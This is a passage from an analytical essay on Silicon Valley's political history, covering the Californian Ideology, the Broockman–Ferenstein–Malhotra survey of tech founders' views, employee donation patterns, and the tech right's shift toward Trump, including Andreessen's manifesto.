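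The Californian Ideology suited what the essay calls the "virtual class", the programmers, designers and engineers hired on fixed-term contracts. They were well paid and, like artists, largely controlled their own work, but they had no job security and could not challenge the market they depended on. According to the ideology, they could be "both hip and rich".

Barbrook and Cameron next attack the creed's history. The British government paid £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. American taxpayers supported the internet for its first twenty years, and hobbyists wrote much of its software for free. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the microchip market, Californian chip makers joined a government-sponsored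 cartel. Barbrook and Cameron conclude that the real choice is what kind of mixed economy to have.

This is a good answer to the claim that entrepreneurs built the internet alone. It works less well against the Magna Carta's proposals, because a government can fund useful research and still do harm by regulating the market that grows out of it. Dyson and colleagues point out that personal computers reached ordinary people without any programme to subsidise them. Barbrook and Cameron reply with the example of Minitel, a network that France's state telephone company launched in 1981 with free terminals. Millions of people were soon using it to book tickets and flirt. But Barbrook and Cameron admit that Minitel's technology was already dated by the mid-1990s, and Barbrook now says that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to build a larger version together would have been really difficult.

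The authors also argue that the creed was drifting to the right because its followers did not want to pay for the society around them. They point out that Thomas Jefferson, the followers' favourite hero, wrote about liberty while owning nearly 200 people. They fear that a network open only to those who could afford it would divide Americans further, whereas Barlow described a world open to all.

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron did no research in the Bay Area for "The Californian Ideology". Barbrook told Schneider that they were too busy setting up a master's course at the University of Westminster, and that the essay was partly meant to attract students. They relied on *Wired*, other publications and online sources. The essay captured *Wired*'s tone in 1995, but they had no way of knowing how many Californian engineers agreed with the magazine.

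Barbrook still does not think he and Cameron got anything wrong, but he says they left out the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made free markets look like the only option everywhere. He also praises Fred Turner for tracing *Wired*'s editors to the New Communalists, who were never on the left. Turner's account somewhat weakens the essay, which treats hippies and the New Left as nearly the same movement. If Turner is right, the people around *Wired* changed their politics less than the essay implies. In his introduction to *The Internet Revolution* (Barbrook and Cameron, 2015), Barbrook says the essay was meant to expose several mistakes, including identifying 1990s Silicon Valley with the hippies, so readers who cite it as proof that the industry was once left-wing are using it against his wishes.

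He also doubts that ideas had much to do with the creed's success. He and Cameron borrowed their title from Marx and Engels, and they saw ideology as a product of economic conditions. During the internet boom, companies kept hiring away their students with enormous salaries, even though the students had presumably read the essay.

### A reactionary strand

Borsook watched the same culture from inside. She grew up in Pasadena among the children of engineers who worked on the space programme, voted for New Deal Democrats and thought government did good things. *Cyber selfish* (Borsook, 1996) describes the technologists she met in Silicon Valley twenty years later, who supported abortion rights and tolerated drugs but were "ravingly anti-government". When *BYTE* called for subsidised internet access in schools and libraries, it drew heavy protest. On the WELL, in liberal northern California,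 opinions in a discussion of gun control ranged from mildly to rabidly opposed.

Borsook uses "technolibertarian" for a mindset that registered Democrats and Republicans can share, and she says it had been in Silicon Valley from the beginning. Much of her evidence is anecdotal, such as the rich host who complained all week about the building code at Lake Tahoe. But she also telephoned J.A. English-Lueck, an anthropologist whose team was studying the valley over several years. English-Lueck recognised the description at once and told her, "We see that all the time!" When Borsook's book came out, Salon's reviewer (2000) called it dated on arrival and felt "trapped in late 1996" while reading it. A quarter of a century later, *The New York Times* gave Borsook a full-page profile.

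Becca Lewis, a media scholar at MIT, goes further in The Guardian's *‘Headed for technofascism’* (2025), arguing that the industry's liberal reputation is misleading and that its reactionary foundations were "baked in almost from the beginning". By reactionary she means hostile to feminism, racial equality and the welfare state. In a radio interview, This Is Hell!'s *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, she says that people usually attribute the industry's trouble with women and minorities to unconscious bias, but that she also found fully worked-out ideologies.

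Gilder is her main example. The National Organization for Women named him "Male Chauvinist Pig of the Year" in 1974, which he took as a compliment. In books of the 1970s and 1980s he argued that welfare was destroying the family. He thought starting companies suited men better than women and could make men breadwinners again. His *Wealth and Poverty* (1981) became known as the bible of the Reagan administration. He then turned to Silicon Valley, which he saw as the purest case of what he admired. By the late 1990s so many people followed his investment newsletter that a mention in it could raise a stock's price.

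Two young conservatives, friends of Gilder's, founded the business magazine *Upside* in 1989, and its early subscribers included the venture capitalist Arthur Rock and Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel. In 1990 the magazine ran a cover story on the "pussification" of Silicon Valley, which complained about sensitive men and political correctness, and readers wrote in to praise it. In 1996 Rodgers, the chip maker who opposed corporate welfare, publicly told a nun to get off her "moral high horse" after she objected to the lack of women and minorities on his company's board. The chairs of Hewlett-Packard and Advanced Micro Devices sent their support, and dozens of investors promised to buy more of his company's stock.

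Lewis has also found that right-wing think tanks of the 1980s and 1990s adopted the web early and campaigned for technology entrepreneurs to control telecommunications, according to The Ink's *Is the internet inherently illiberal?*. The Magna Carta fits that pattern well, since Gilder co-wrote it and a think tank published it.

The strand existed and had powerful supporters, but it is harder to show that it was there from the start or that most of the industry agreed with it. Lewis takes most of her evidence from 1981 onwards, when Hewlett-Packard was already more than forty years old. She grants that the business press of the 1990s rarely mentioned gender or openly right-wing politics. Gilder's subscribers wanted stock tips and may have ignored his theology. The editors of *Upside* complained that the valley had gone soft, which suggests that not everyone there agreed with them. Their own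 assistant editor threatened to lead the women on the staff in a walkout, and Michael Malone, a driving force behind the story, later regretted it.

Borsook's evidence also counts against Lewis in one respect. The libertarians she met were pro-choice, while Gilder wanted women back in the home, so a person could share his view of taxes and still find his other views ridiculous. Borsook also describes very different technologists to Duran in *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*. She loved the engineers of the ARPANET, the internet's government-funded predecessor, who shared information freely and weren't in it for the money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group with members in Silicon Valley, worried about surveillance and the environment in the 1980s. She says that such people retired or died and another kind replaced them, which suggests that the industry's politics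 changed rather than being fixed from the start.

Lewis and the essay *Technofascism* (2026) both describe a continuous tradition from Gilder to the investor Peter Thiel. Lewis writes that Thiel and Musk "absorbed the lessons of the 90s", but her article offers no direct evidence that either learned his politics from Gilder or *Upside*. They could have reached similar views in other ways.

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about technology and identifies with the industry, doubts even the milder claim that the industry was libertarian. In *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025), she argues that people in the industry want a government that can get things done, and cites the 2017 survey, which found that technology founders and executives were not libertarians. The survey doesn't show what their predecessors believed in 1995, but it makes it harder to argue that the industry's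 leaders passed on libertarian beliefs unchanged.

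## Progressive: what founders and employees believed when the industry was Democratic

The 2017 survey that Asparouhova cites covered technology founders when most of them were Democrats. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) asked hundreds of them what they wanted from government and sorted the answers into four subjects. Social questions included same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control and the death penalty. Redistribution covered taxes on high incomes and spending on health care and the poor. Regulation covered rules on products and on how companies treat workers, such as whether to regulate Uber like a taxi firm. Globalism covered trade, immigration and how much the United States should care about people elsewhere.

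Broockman and colleagues found that founders supported redistribution but opposed regulation, while in every other group they surveyed, support for one went with support for the other. Someone who is progressive on everything except regulation will vote for Democrats and give them money, but may still fight any law that regulates his company, including a law on AI.

### How the survey worked

Neil Malhotra and David Broockman ran the study from Stanford's business school with the journalist Gregory Ferenstein. Malhotra and Broockman told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that people constantly argued about whether Silicon Valley was libertarian or loyally Democratic, but that nobody had hard data.

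The researchers randomly drew 8,499 founders and chief executives from the 2013 entries in Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They tested questions on some of these people and registered their predictions in advance, so that they could not adjust the theory to fit the results. In the last week of February 2017, about a month after the Google walkout over Trump's travel ban, they sent the main survey to 4,245 others from this sample. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and dropped 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States.

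The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded a technology company with around 100 employees and still ran it. The median company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital, and together the companies had raised more than $19.6 billion.

In the same week the researchers surveyed 1,152 party donors, with extra effort to reach the largest ones, and 1,636 members of the public. Only 4.4% of the public sample, or about 72 people, said they were millionaires, so the comparisons between founders and other rich Americans rely on a rather small group. In March 2018 the researchers asked the same questions of Stanford undergraduates majoring in computer science or biology.

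### Where founders agreed with Democrats

Of the founders, 75.2% had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election and 8.8% had supported Trump; 61.3% identified as Democrats and 14.1% as Republicans.

On social questions they were as liberal as Democratic donors and well to the left of ordinary Democrats. Almost all (96%) supported same-sex marriage, 82% favoured gun control, 79% saw abortion as a matter of personal choice, and 67% opposed the death penalty.

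The founders' views on globalism were also close to those of Democratic donors. Among the founders, 87% supported free trade agreements and 56% wanted more immigration, which was 15 points higher than the share of ordinary Democrats who did. Another question found that 44% agreed that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, which suggests that the founders were not simply repeating the Democratic platform.

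The answers on redistribution surprised the researchers most. Among founders, 76% supported higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 a year and 83% supported them on incomes above $1 million, though many would have had to pay these taxes themselves. Universal health care was supported by 82%, even if it meant raising taxes, and 59% wanted the federal government to spend more on the poor, while 6% wanted it to spend less. Malhotra told Gelfand that founders were more liberal on redistribution than traditional Democrats, but the paper's results support only the claim that they were about as liberal.

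Founders also disagreed with some Democrats about the purpose of redistribution. In *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, published by Brookings, Ferenstein reports that 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that reduced inequality but slowed growth. He thinks founders cared about raising everyone's living standards, whereas Democrats like Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren cared about closing the gap between groups. Founders were willing to pay for a safety net, but they preferred private organisations to run publicly funded programmes, and more of them disagreed than agreed that the government runs its programmes for the poor well.

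### Where they agreed with Republican donors

Founders were more hostile to regulation than ordinary Republicans, and on average about as hostile as Republican donors. They especially disliked employment rules. Among founders, 82% said it was too hard to fire workers and the government should make it easier, while most Democrats wanted the government to make it harder. Most founders (74%) also wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors. And 70% said the government should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis, about 30 points more than among Democrats.

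Broockman and colleagues then asked people to choose between four positions that combined redistribution with regulation.

| | Regulate tightly and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate tightly only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
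| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |

If "progressive" includes wanting to regulate business, fewer than one founder in five was progressive on economic questions. The word "tightly" may have put off some founders who wanted moderate rules, but most Democratic donors accepted the same wording.

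Founders did not think of themselves as libertarians either. Only 23.5% agreed with a statement in favour of a government limited to defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. The statement is a strict test, though, since the 1994 Magna Carta for cyberspace supported antitrust law and a tax break for computers, which are also hard to reconcile with it. The answers are good evidence against strict libertarianism among founders, but a person could reject the statement and still think that the government should leave the internet alone.

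People have called the founders' combination of views "liberaltarian". Malhotra described it to Gelfand as letting markets work and redistributing the income afterwards. A reader commenting on Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, gave a less flattering description, "libertarians who are willing to pay their taxes". The commenter added that a boss who can fire people for no good reason can ruin their lives, and that taxes do not repair that harm.

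### Values or self-interest

Founders employ people, so they have a reason to want firing to be easy. Broockman and colleagues accept that self-interest explains some of the answers, but argue that values do too. In their theory, people's values stay fairly stable through adult life, and an industry attracts people who share certain values.

They measured some of these values indirectly. To find out how authoritarian respondents were, they asked which qualities mattered more in a child, such as curiosity or good manners. To find out how cosmopolitan respondents were, they asked whether respondents had a passport, had been to Africa, Asia or South America, or had ever eaten sushi. Founders scored as very cosmopolitan and not at all authoritarian, although several of the cosmopolitan questions probably also measure income.

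Their main experiment was about surge pricing. Uber raises fares when many people want a car at once, such as when a concert ends. The researchers asked a random half of each group whether this was fair, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on a holiday, when demand for flowers is high. If founders were only defending their own industry, we would expect them to approve of Uber's prices and be less sure about the florists'.

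Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' pricing was fair. In the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's pricing was fair, and most people in both parties thought the florists' was unfair. So founders seem to believe that prices in general should follow demand, even in businesses where they have no stake. But someone can believe this and still want the government to regulate those businesses in other ways, such as by inspecting the florists' vans.

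A second experiment tested views on regulation. Some people saw the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good", while others saw the same statement about the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. Founders agreed somewhat more when the statement was about technology. So did ordinary Democrats, and the difference was larger among Democratic donors than among founders. The researchers conclude that founders were not giving their own industry special treatment, since people with no stake in it made the same exception.

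One result from the same experiment fits the paper's argument less well. On a scale from 1 to 4, founders and ordinary Democrats both averaged 2.6 when the statement was about business in general. When it was about banks and other financial companies, founders dropped to 2.1 and ordinary Democrats only to 2.4. Founders were therefore friendlier to regulating finance than the average Democratic voter, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to regulation. They may have mostly opposed regulation of hiring, firing and new products.

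In a third test, the researchers asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technological areas (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). Founders wanted less regulation than Democrats did, by roughly the same amount in both sets, which supports the claim that founders were not just protecting their own industry.

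But more founders wanted regulation to increase than to decrease, for both the older industries and the technological ones. On a scale where 0 is an increase, 0.5 is no change and 1 is a decrease, the paper's regression puts founders at about 0.28 for the older industries and 0.35 for the technological ones. In 2017 there were few rules on drones or self-driving cars, so asking for a few more was a small commitment. Still, self-driving cars were the survey's closest topic to AI, and founders' answers to that set of questions differed from the way Republican donors answer questions about business.

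The Stanford students are the best evidence that people hold these views before they make money in technology. When they chose between the four positions in the table, 57% of computer science students wanted redistribution without tight regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students at the same university. The computer science students also agreed with founders about surge pricing and the florists. They had no employees to pay, so that cannot explain their views, though they may have been thinking of the companies they hoped to start. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that students who expected to be rich would also have opposed taxes on the rich.

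The students' views on labour unions were similar to those of other Democrats. A general trust in markets may therefore lead people into the industry, while a dislike of unions may develop later, from managing people or spending time with others who do. Among founders, 76% wanted private-sector unions to have less influence and 72% wanted the same for public-sector unions, even though teachers' unions, for example, do not bargain with software companies.

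Ferenstein argues that optimism about the future unites these opinions. Before the survey, he and his colleagues interviewed dozens of founders, and he thought the founders had worked out a coherent philosophy. In his account, they like immigration and trade because mixing people produces new ideas, and they like charter schools, publicly funded schools that often have no teachers' union, because those schools can experiment and can fire bad teachers. This may be right, but an articulate founder can also build a philosophy around his interests, and the florist example is better evidence than interviews for telling whether he has.

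### Whom the survey missed

The 16% response rate is respectable for busy people and more than double the rate the researchers got from party donors. They compared respondents with the Crunchbase list and found a close match, except that people whose companies had shut down were harder to reach. They could not tell from this comparison whether Democrats were more willing than Republicans to answer a university's survey in the second month of Trump's presidency. But they point out that the industry's donations also leaned Democratic, which makes a large bias less likely.

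A more serious problem with using the survey today is that it included few of the people whose money now matters most. The researchers sampled founders and chief executives, which left out people who only invested in companies. A founder with 100 employees and a few million dollars may have little in common with Musk. The researchers also have donation records for the technology entrepreneurs among the 400 richest Americans, who had likewise long given more to Democrats than to Republicans. But those records don't show whether this richer group was as enthusiastic as the surveyed founders about taxing the very rich.

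The sample was also out of date when the researchers used it, and left out companies founded after 2013, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers didn't ask about testing AI models before release, or about who should pay when they cause harm. A founder who wanted to fire people more easily in 2017 could also want strict rules for a technology he thought might be catastrophic, without contradicting himself.

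Broockman and colleagues expected founders to stay in the Democratic Party and pull it to the right on regulation. Most of the Democratic donors they surveyed also expected technology entrepreneurs to gain influence in the party, and almost none expected them to lose it. Malhotra thinks founders did pull the party their way under Barack Obama, whose administration he describes as fairly lax with the industry. By November 2023, when the Biden administration was suing Google, he wrote that the industry no longer fitted either party. He suspected that founders had moved to the right on newer issues, such as Covid lockdowns, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since.

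The donors' forecast now looks wrong. In October 2026 Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), wrote that hostility to the industry had defined the Democrats' midterm campaign. He contrasted this with the decades, from Al Gore to Obama's 2007 visit to Google's headquarters, when the party presented itself as the friend of a digital future.

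### How employees came to give to Democrats

Employees' beliefs are harder to determine because most of the evidence is their donations, which show which party they supported but not what they thought about taxes or regulation.

In 1992 the computer industry gave $1.6 million to national campaigns and ranked 53rd among American industries, according to Internet News' *Tech Backed Kerry in 2004*. By 2000 it ranked eighth. Companies had realized that the federal government could hurt them, partly because it was trying to break up Microsoft.

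The industry was not yet Democratic in the 2000 election cycle. The Los Angeles Times article *Technology Firms Getting Into the Spirit of (Political) Giving* reported that computer and internet companies gave 51% of their money to Democrats and 47% to Republicans, counting gifts from employees, executives and company committees. Oracle gave 80% to Republicans, and Dell gave them nearly two thirds. George W. Bush raised about $1 million from the industry, roughly twice as much as Al Gore, who was famous for his interest in technology.

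In April 2000, technology executives and their employees were politically divided in the opposite way from today. The Washington Times' *Rank and file slightly favor Republicans* (2000) examined donations from 200 companies and found that the industry's elite favoured Democrats by more than two to one, while ordinary employees leaned slightly Republican. At Microsoft, dozens of executives had given more than $1 million, most of it to Democrats, even though a Democratic administration was suing the company, but 53% of individual donations from employees to candidates went to Republicans. A campaign-finance analyst told the newspaper that both parties had gone west early to raise money from Silicon Valley's millionaires, who were easy to gather in a room, but that the Democrats had a better idea of who the industry's people were.

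By 2004 the industry was giving more to John Kerry ($2.6 million) than to Bush ($1.9 million), but companies still differed widely. Google gave the largest share to Democrats, 98%, but its donations totalled only $207,000. Microsoft gave about 60% to Democrats, while Dell gave 77% to Republicans. Nine of the 20 largest donors among technology companies favoured Republicans.

The companies that later grew fastest were the Democratic ones. Business Insider published figures from the data firm GovPredict showing that, since 2004, staff at Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google had sent more than 90% of their donations to Democrats. Some of the industry's move to the left may therefore reflect a change in which companies people had in mind, as Google hired tens of thousands of people, rather than a change of views at companies like Dell.

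American business leaders as a whole also moved left. Steel (2025), in *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, examined the donations and other political behaviour of 97,469 directors and executives. On average, they moved from modestly conservative in 2001 to centrist by 2022, mainly because newcomers replaced those who left.

Journalists have counted donations from the largest companies in every recent cycle, but with different measures. The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) gives the share of all employee donations that went to Democrats. In October 2022, The Information gave the share that went to Republican candidates and committees at four companies combined. For 2024, Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* covers only gifts to Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and includes those from owners and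 close family members.

| Cycle | Whose donations | To Democrats | To Republicans | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta together | not given | 8% | The Information |
| 2020 | The same four | not given | 5% | The Information |
| 2020 | Google | 88% | not given | The Markup |
| 2020 | Apple | 84% | not given | The Markup |
| 2020 | Facebook; Amazon | 77% each | not given | The Markup |
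| 2022, to October | The same four | not given | 15% | The Information |
| 2024, Harris or Trump only | Alphabet | over 97% | under 3% | Fox Business |
| 2024, Harris or Trump only | Microsoft | about 93% | about 7% | Fox Business |
| 2024, Harris or Trump only | Amazon | about 90% | about 10% | Fox Business |

The two counts for 2020 are consistent, because some employees give to committees that belong to neither party, probably including their own company's committee. Both counts are below the 98% that The New Republic gives for the industry that year.

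The rise to 15% in 2022 was the first sign in these figures that employees might be moving to the right. The Information called the move slight and the donors "still overwhelmingly liberal". The share had nearly doubled since the previous midterms, but from a very low starting point. It is unclear whether the share kept rising. Alphabet's staff gave Harris $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump, but that comparison would leave out an employee who wanted a Republican Senate and could not stand Trump.

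The most quoted figure for 2024 covers more than the technology industry. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 80% of donations from the "communications and electronics" sector went to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups* puts the sector's share at 79%. But the sector also includes film studios, publishers and telephone companies, and in 2004 Hollywood gave more than the computer industry did. The party split also excludes money for outside groups such as super PACs, which received about a third of the sector's $493 million. The largest Republican gifts go to these groups, so the 79% figure can be right even if, as Claypool reports, 74% of the money from a few very rich donors favoured Republicans.

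These employees also don't represent their companies' whole workforce. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets told Reuters, in a story ThePrint carried, that campaign donations come mostly from corporate staff, who have more money to spare than a warehouse worker or a cashier. Amazon's 90% figure for Harris therefore mainly reflects donations from its office staff.

It is also unclear whether employees shared the founders' views on regulation. They had little to do with unions for most of this period, although KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI and immigration enforcement are giving them new reasons to organise. Transformer finds that Anthropic employees are donating to candidates who want stricter rules for AI, which would not have fit the politics of most founders surveyed in 2017.

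By 2024 the division that The Washington Times found in 2000 had reversed. Workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple overwhelmingly backed Democrats in that year's election, but their chief executives stood beside Trump at his inauguration, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. The gap was widest at Musk's companies. Jones (2024) found in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small amounts, while Musk had spent more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans.

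## The tech right: who moved, why, and who moved back

Musk was the best-known member of the tech right, which is what journalists now call the founders and investors who openly backed Trump or the Republican Party from about 2024, and their allies. The group was small at first. In a 2024 essay, The New York Review of Books counted Musk and about a dozen other senior figures, and judged that only a minority of even the industry's rich supported Trump. Before Joe Biden withdrew, eight of the top twenty contributors to his campaign came from Silicon Valley.

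Members of the group wanted different things from Trump. Most were venture capitalists who wanted fewer rules and lower taxes for themselves and the companies they owned. Others were nationalists who wanted the government to buy more weapons and surveillance systems from young companies. The nationalists included Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the military technology company Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. An investor could want both. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, owned part of Anduril and had a fund for companies "supporting the national interest".

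A much smaller group doubted democracy itself. Its best-known figure is Peter Thiel, who had decided by 2009 that freedom and democracy were incompatible. The essay describes him as good at promoting younger men who share his taste for "reactionary authoritarianism". Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) finds a "right-wing intelligentsia" at San Francisco literary gatherings, where left-liberals and nationalists mix. That suggests these ideas have an audience beyond a few billionaires, but its size is hard to judge because people may attend without sharing the views.

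### Who moved before the inauguration

The table combines the essay's account with Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a hostile but detailed report from the group that published Claypool's donation figures. Everyone in the table is a venture capitalist except Musk and Kratsios, a technology executive and policy official.

| Person | Republican before? | What he did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | No; quit Trump's business councils in 2017 over climate policy | Endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent about $290 million backing him |
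| Chamath Palihapitiya | No; said in 2016 that he would throw someone off his board for donating to Trump | Sat beside Trump at a fundraiser in June 2024 |
| Marc Andreessen | Partly; backed Mitt Romney in 2012, Democrats in other years | Endorsed Trump in July 2024 and gave over $5 million to groups backing him |
| David Sacks | Partly; backed Romney in 2012 | Held the June fundraiser at his home, which brought in $12 million |
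| Doug Leone | Yes; a longtime Republican donor | Gave $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC |
| Peter Thiel | Yes; Trump's most prominent technology backer in 2016 | Had given nothing to the 2024 campaign when the essay appeared |
| Michael Kratsios | Yes; worked in Trump's first White House | Helped to lead technology policy for the transition |

Only Musk and Palihapitiya look like straightforward converts. Thiel had cooled on Trump, whose first administration he called "crazier" and "more dangerous" than he expected. Horowitz is harder to place because he endorsed Trump alongside Andreessen and gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, then gave the same amount to one supporting Kamala Harris.

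The heads of the largest companies mostly made peace with Trump later. Jeff Bezos gave him no campaign money, but in late October 2024 he stopped *The Washington Post*, which he owns, from endorsing Harris. Within hours of the news, executives from his rocket company, Blue Origin, met Trump. An editor who resigned accused Bezos of blocking the endorsement as part of a deal with Trump.

Soon after the election, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, or their chief executives, each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. "They all hated me in my first term," Trump said in May 2025. Public Citizen counts $35 million from technology companies and executives, excluding cryptocurrency firms, out of a record total of $239 million.

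A gift to a president who has already won is weak evidence that the giver wanted him to win. Counting executives who gave such gifts as members of the tech right broadens the term to include anyone who wanted to be on good terms with the government.

Trump gave the most important jobs to people who had supported him earlier. He put Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, an initiative to cut federal agencies and their staff. Andreessen helped, and called himself an unpaid intern. Kratsios became head of the White House science and technology office, and Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks said he had sold most of his AI holdings, but according to Public Citizen, *The New York Times* later found that he had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

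### Andreessen's broken "Deal"

Andreessen has explained his move in more detail than the others have. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had been "a Democrat in good standing", according to Fortune (2024). In an interview recorded after the 2024 election at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he described an unspoken agreement from the 1990s that he calls "the Deal". Under it, an entrepreneur built a company, created jobs, got rich and gave the money to charity. In return, the press admired him, presidents invited him to the White House, and American diplomats helped if a foreign government seized his goods.

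He speaks well of the Democrats of that period. He took part in the first presidential webcast with Bill Clinton in 1996, and he credits Al Gore with the legislation that funded the internet's backbone and the supercomputer centre in Illinois where he did his early work. Barbrook and Cameron complained that entrepreneurs forgot what taxpayers had built, and his account supports their point about public funding.

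In Andreessen's account, the Deal worked until 2012 and began to fail in 2013, when young employees became politically active. He thinks the Iraq war, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalised them at college. He sat on Facebook's board and heard some of the industry's first discussions of how to define hate speech and misinformation, and he believes those discussions led to political censorship.

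Andreessen later told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that these young people had become "some version of radical Marxist". A blog post with the same title as the interview, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, responds that they were having a "much-needed moral awakening". It adds that Bernie Sanders only wants universal health care and properly enforced antitrust law.

Andreessen still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, on the principle that "traditional awful is better than radical awful". He began to have doubts in 2018 or 2019 and calls the Biden years "completely insane". In the Douthat interview, quoted by Mind Matters, he recalls a conversation from that time about how the government could control AI. The answer, he says, was that officials had classified "entire areas of physics" during the cold war and would do the same for mathematics or AI if they had to.

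Some of Andreessen's account doesn't fit the record well. He says that when he reached Silicon Valley in the 1990s, basically everybody there under 50 was a Democrat. But The Washington Times found in 2000 that ordinary technology employees leaned slightly Republican in their donations, so he may be remembering the founders he knew. He also reminded his Hoover interviewer that he had made a "brief detour" to Romney in 2012, the last year in which, by his account, the Deal still worked. He doesn't explain the detour, and the trouble with employees in 2013 came too late to have caused it.

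### The manifesto and the "Little Tech" agenda

In October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump, Andreessen set out his beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He claims that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since the first two have limits, he argues, only technology can keep growth going forever. He also argues that free markets direct technology better than planners can, because prices carry information that no planner has. He concludes that slowing technology down does harm.

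He applies this to AI with no exceptions. AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so he regards any slowdown as lives lost and calls those deaths "a form of murder". He counts the lives AI might save but not any it might end. He mentions existential risk, the possibility that a technology could destroy humanity, only in a list with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", as one of the names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign". He does not answer the argument that AI could be catastrophic.

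Andreessen writes that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy" and that some of its followers are left wing. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer's view is more convincing, because Andreessen's list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and the precautionary principle, the idea that new technologies should wait until someone shows they are safe.

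His economics, though, differ less from the old industry's than his tone makes them seem. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that "protects the vulnerable", although he rejects a universal basic income. The founders who answered the 2017 survey also wanted free markets with a safety net.

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" that is too politically mixed to read as a party programme. It includes Stewart Brand and Buckminster Fuller, both associated with the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and George Gilder. It also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who became a supporter of Mussolini, and Nick Land, a philosopher hostile to democracy, from whom Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine". Marinetti and Land are the best evidence in the text for an anti-democratic strand. But the list also has Bertrand Russell and Brad DeLong, an economist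 who worked in Clinton's Treasury, and Andreessen writes elsewhere that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace".

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz argue that bad government policy has become the greatest threat to start-ups, which they call Little Tech to distinguish them from the tech giants. They promise to back or oppose politicians "regardless of party". Eleven days later they released a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden*, endorsing Trump.

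Their complaints about cryptocurrency were the most concrete. Gary Gensler, Biden's chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, treated most digital currencies as securities, like shares, so the companies that traded them had to obey securities law. Andreessen and Horowitz also accuse regulators of pressing banks to cut off start-ups that the regulators disliked.

On AI, they worried mostly about future regulation. Biden's executive order of October 2023 largely asked officials for studies and guidelines, though it also required developers of large models to share their safety test results with the government. Andreessen feared that start-ups could not afford to comply with further rules and that a few big companies would end up as a cartel, "an OPEC of AI".

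Biden also proposed a minimum tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, counting gains on assets they had not sold. A founder whose shares rose from $200 million to $300 million could owe up to $25 million on the increase without having sold any. Venture capitalists help set the value of private companies, and a high valuation would also mean a higher tax bill. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw", although The New York Review of Books said it had no chance of passing Congress.

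### What the critics say

The essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the move to how venture capitalists make money. American funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022 and 60% less the next year. Interest rates had risen, and investors found it harder to cash out by listing a start-up on the stock market or selling it to a larger company. Biden's antitrust officials were discouraging some of those acquisitions. Investors also hoped that Trump would give more contracts to the companies they owned, including for the border surveillance towers that Anduril was already supplying.

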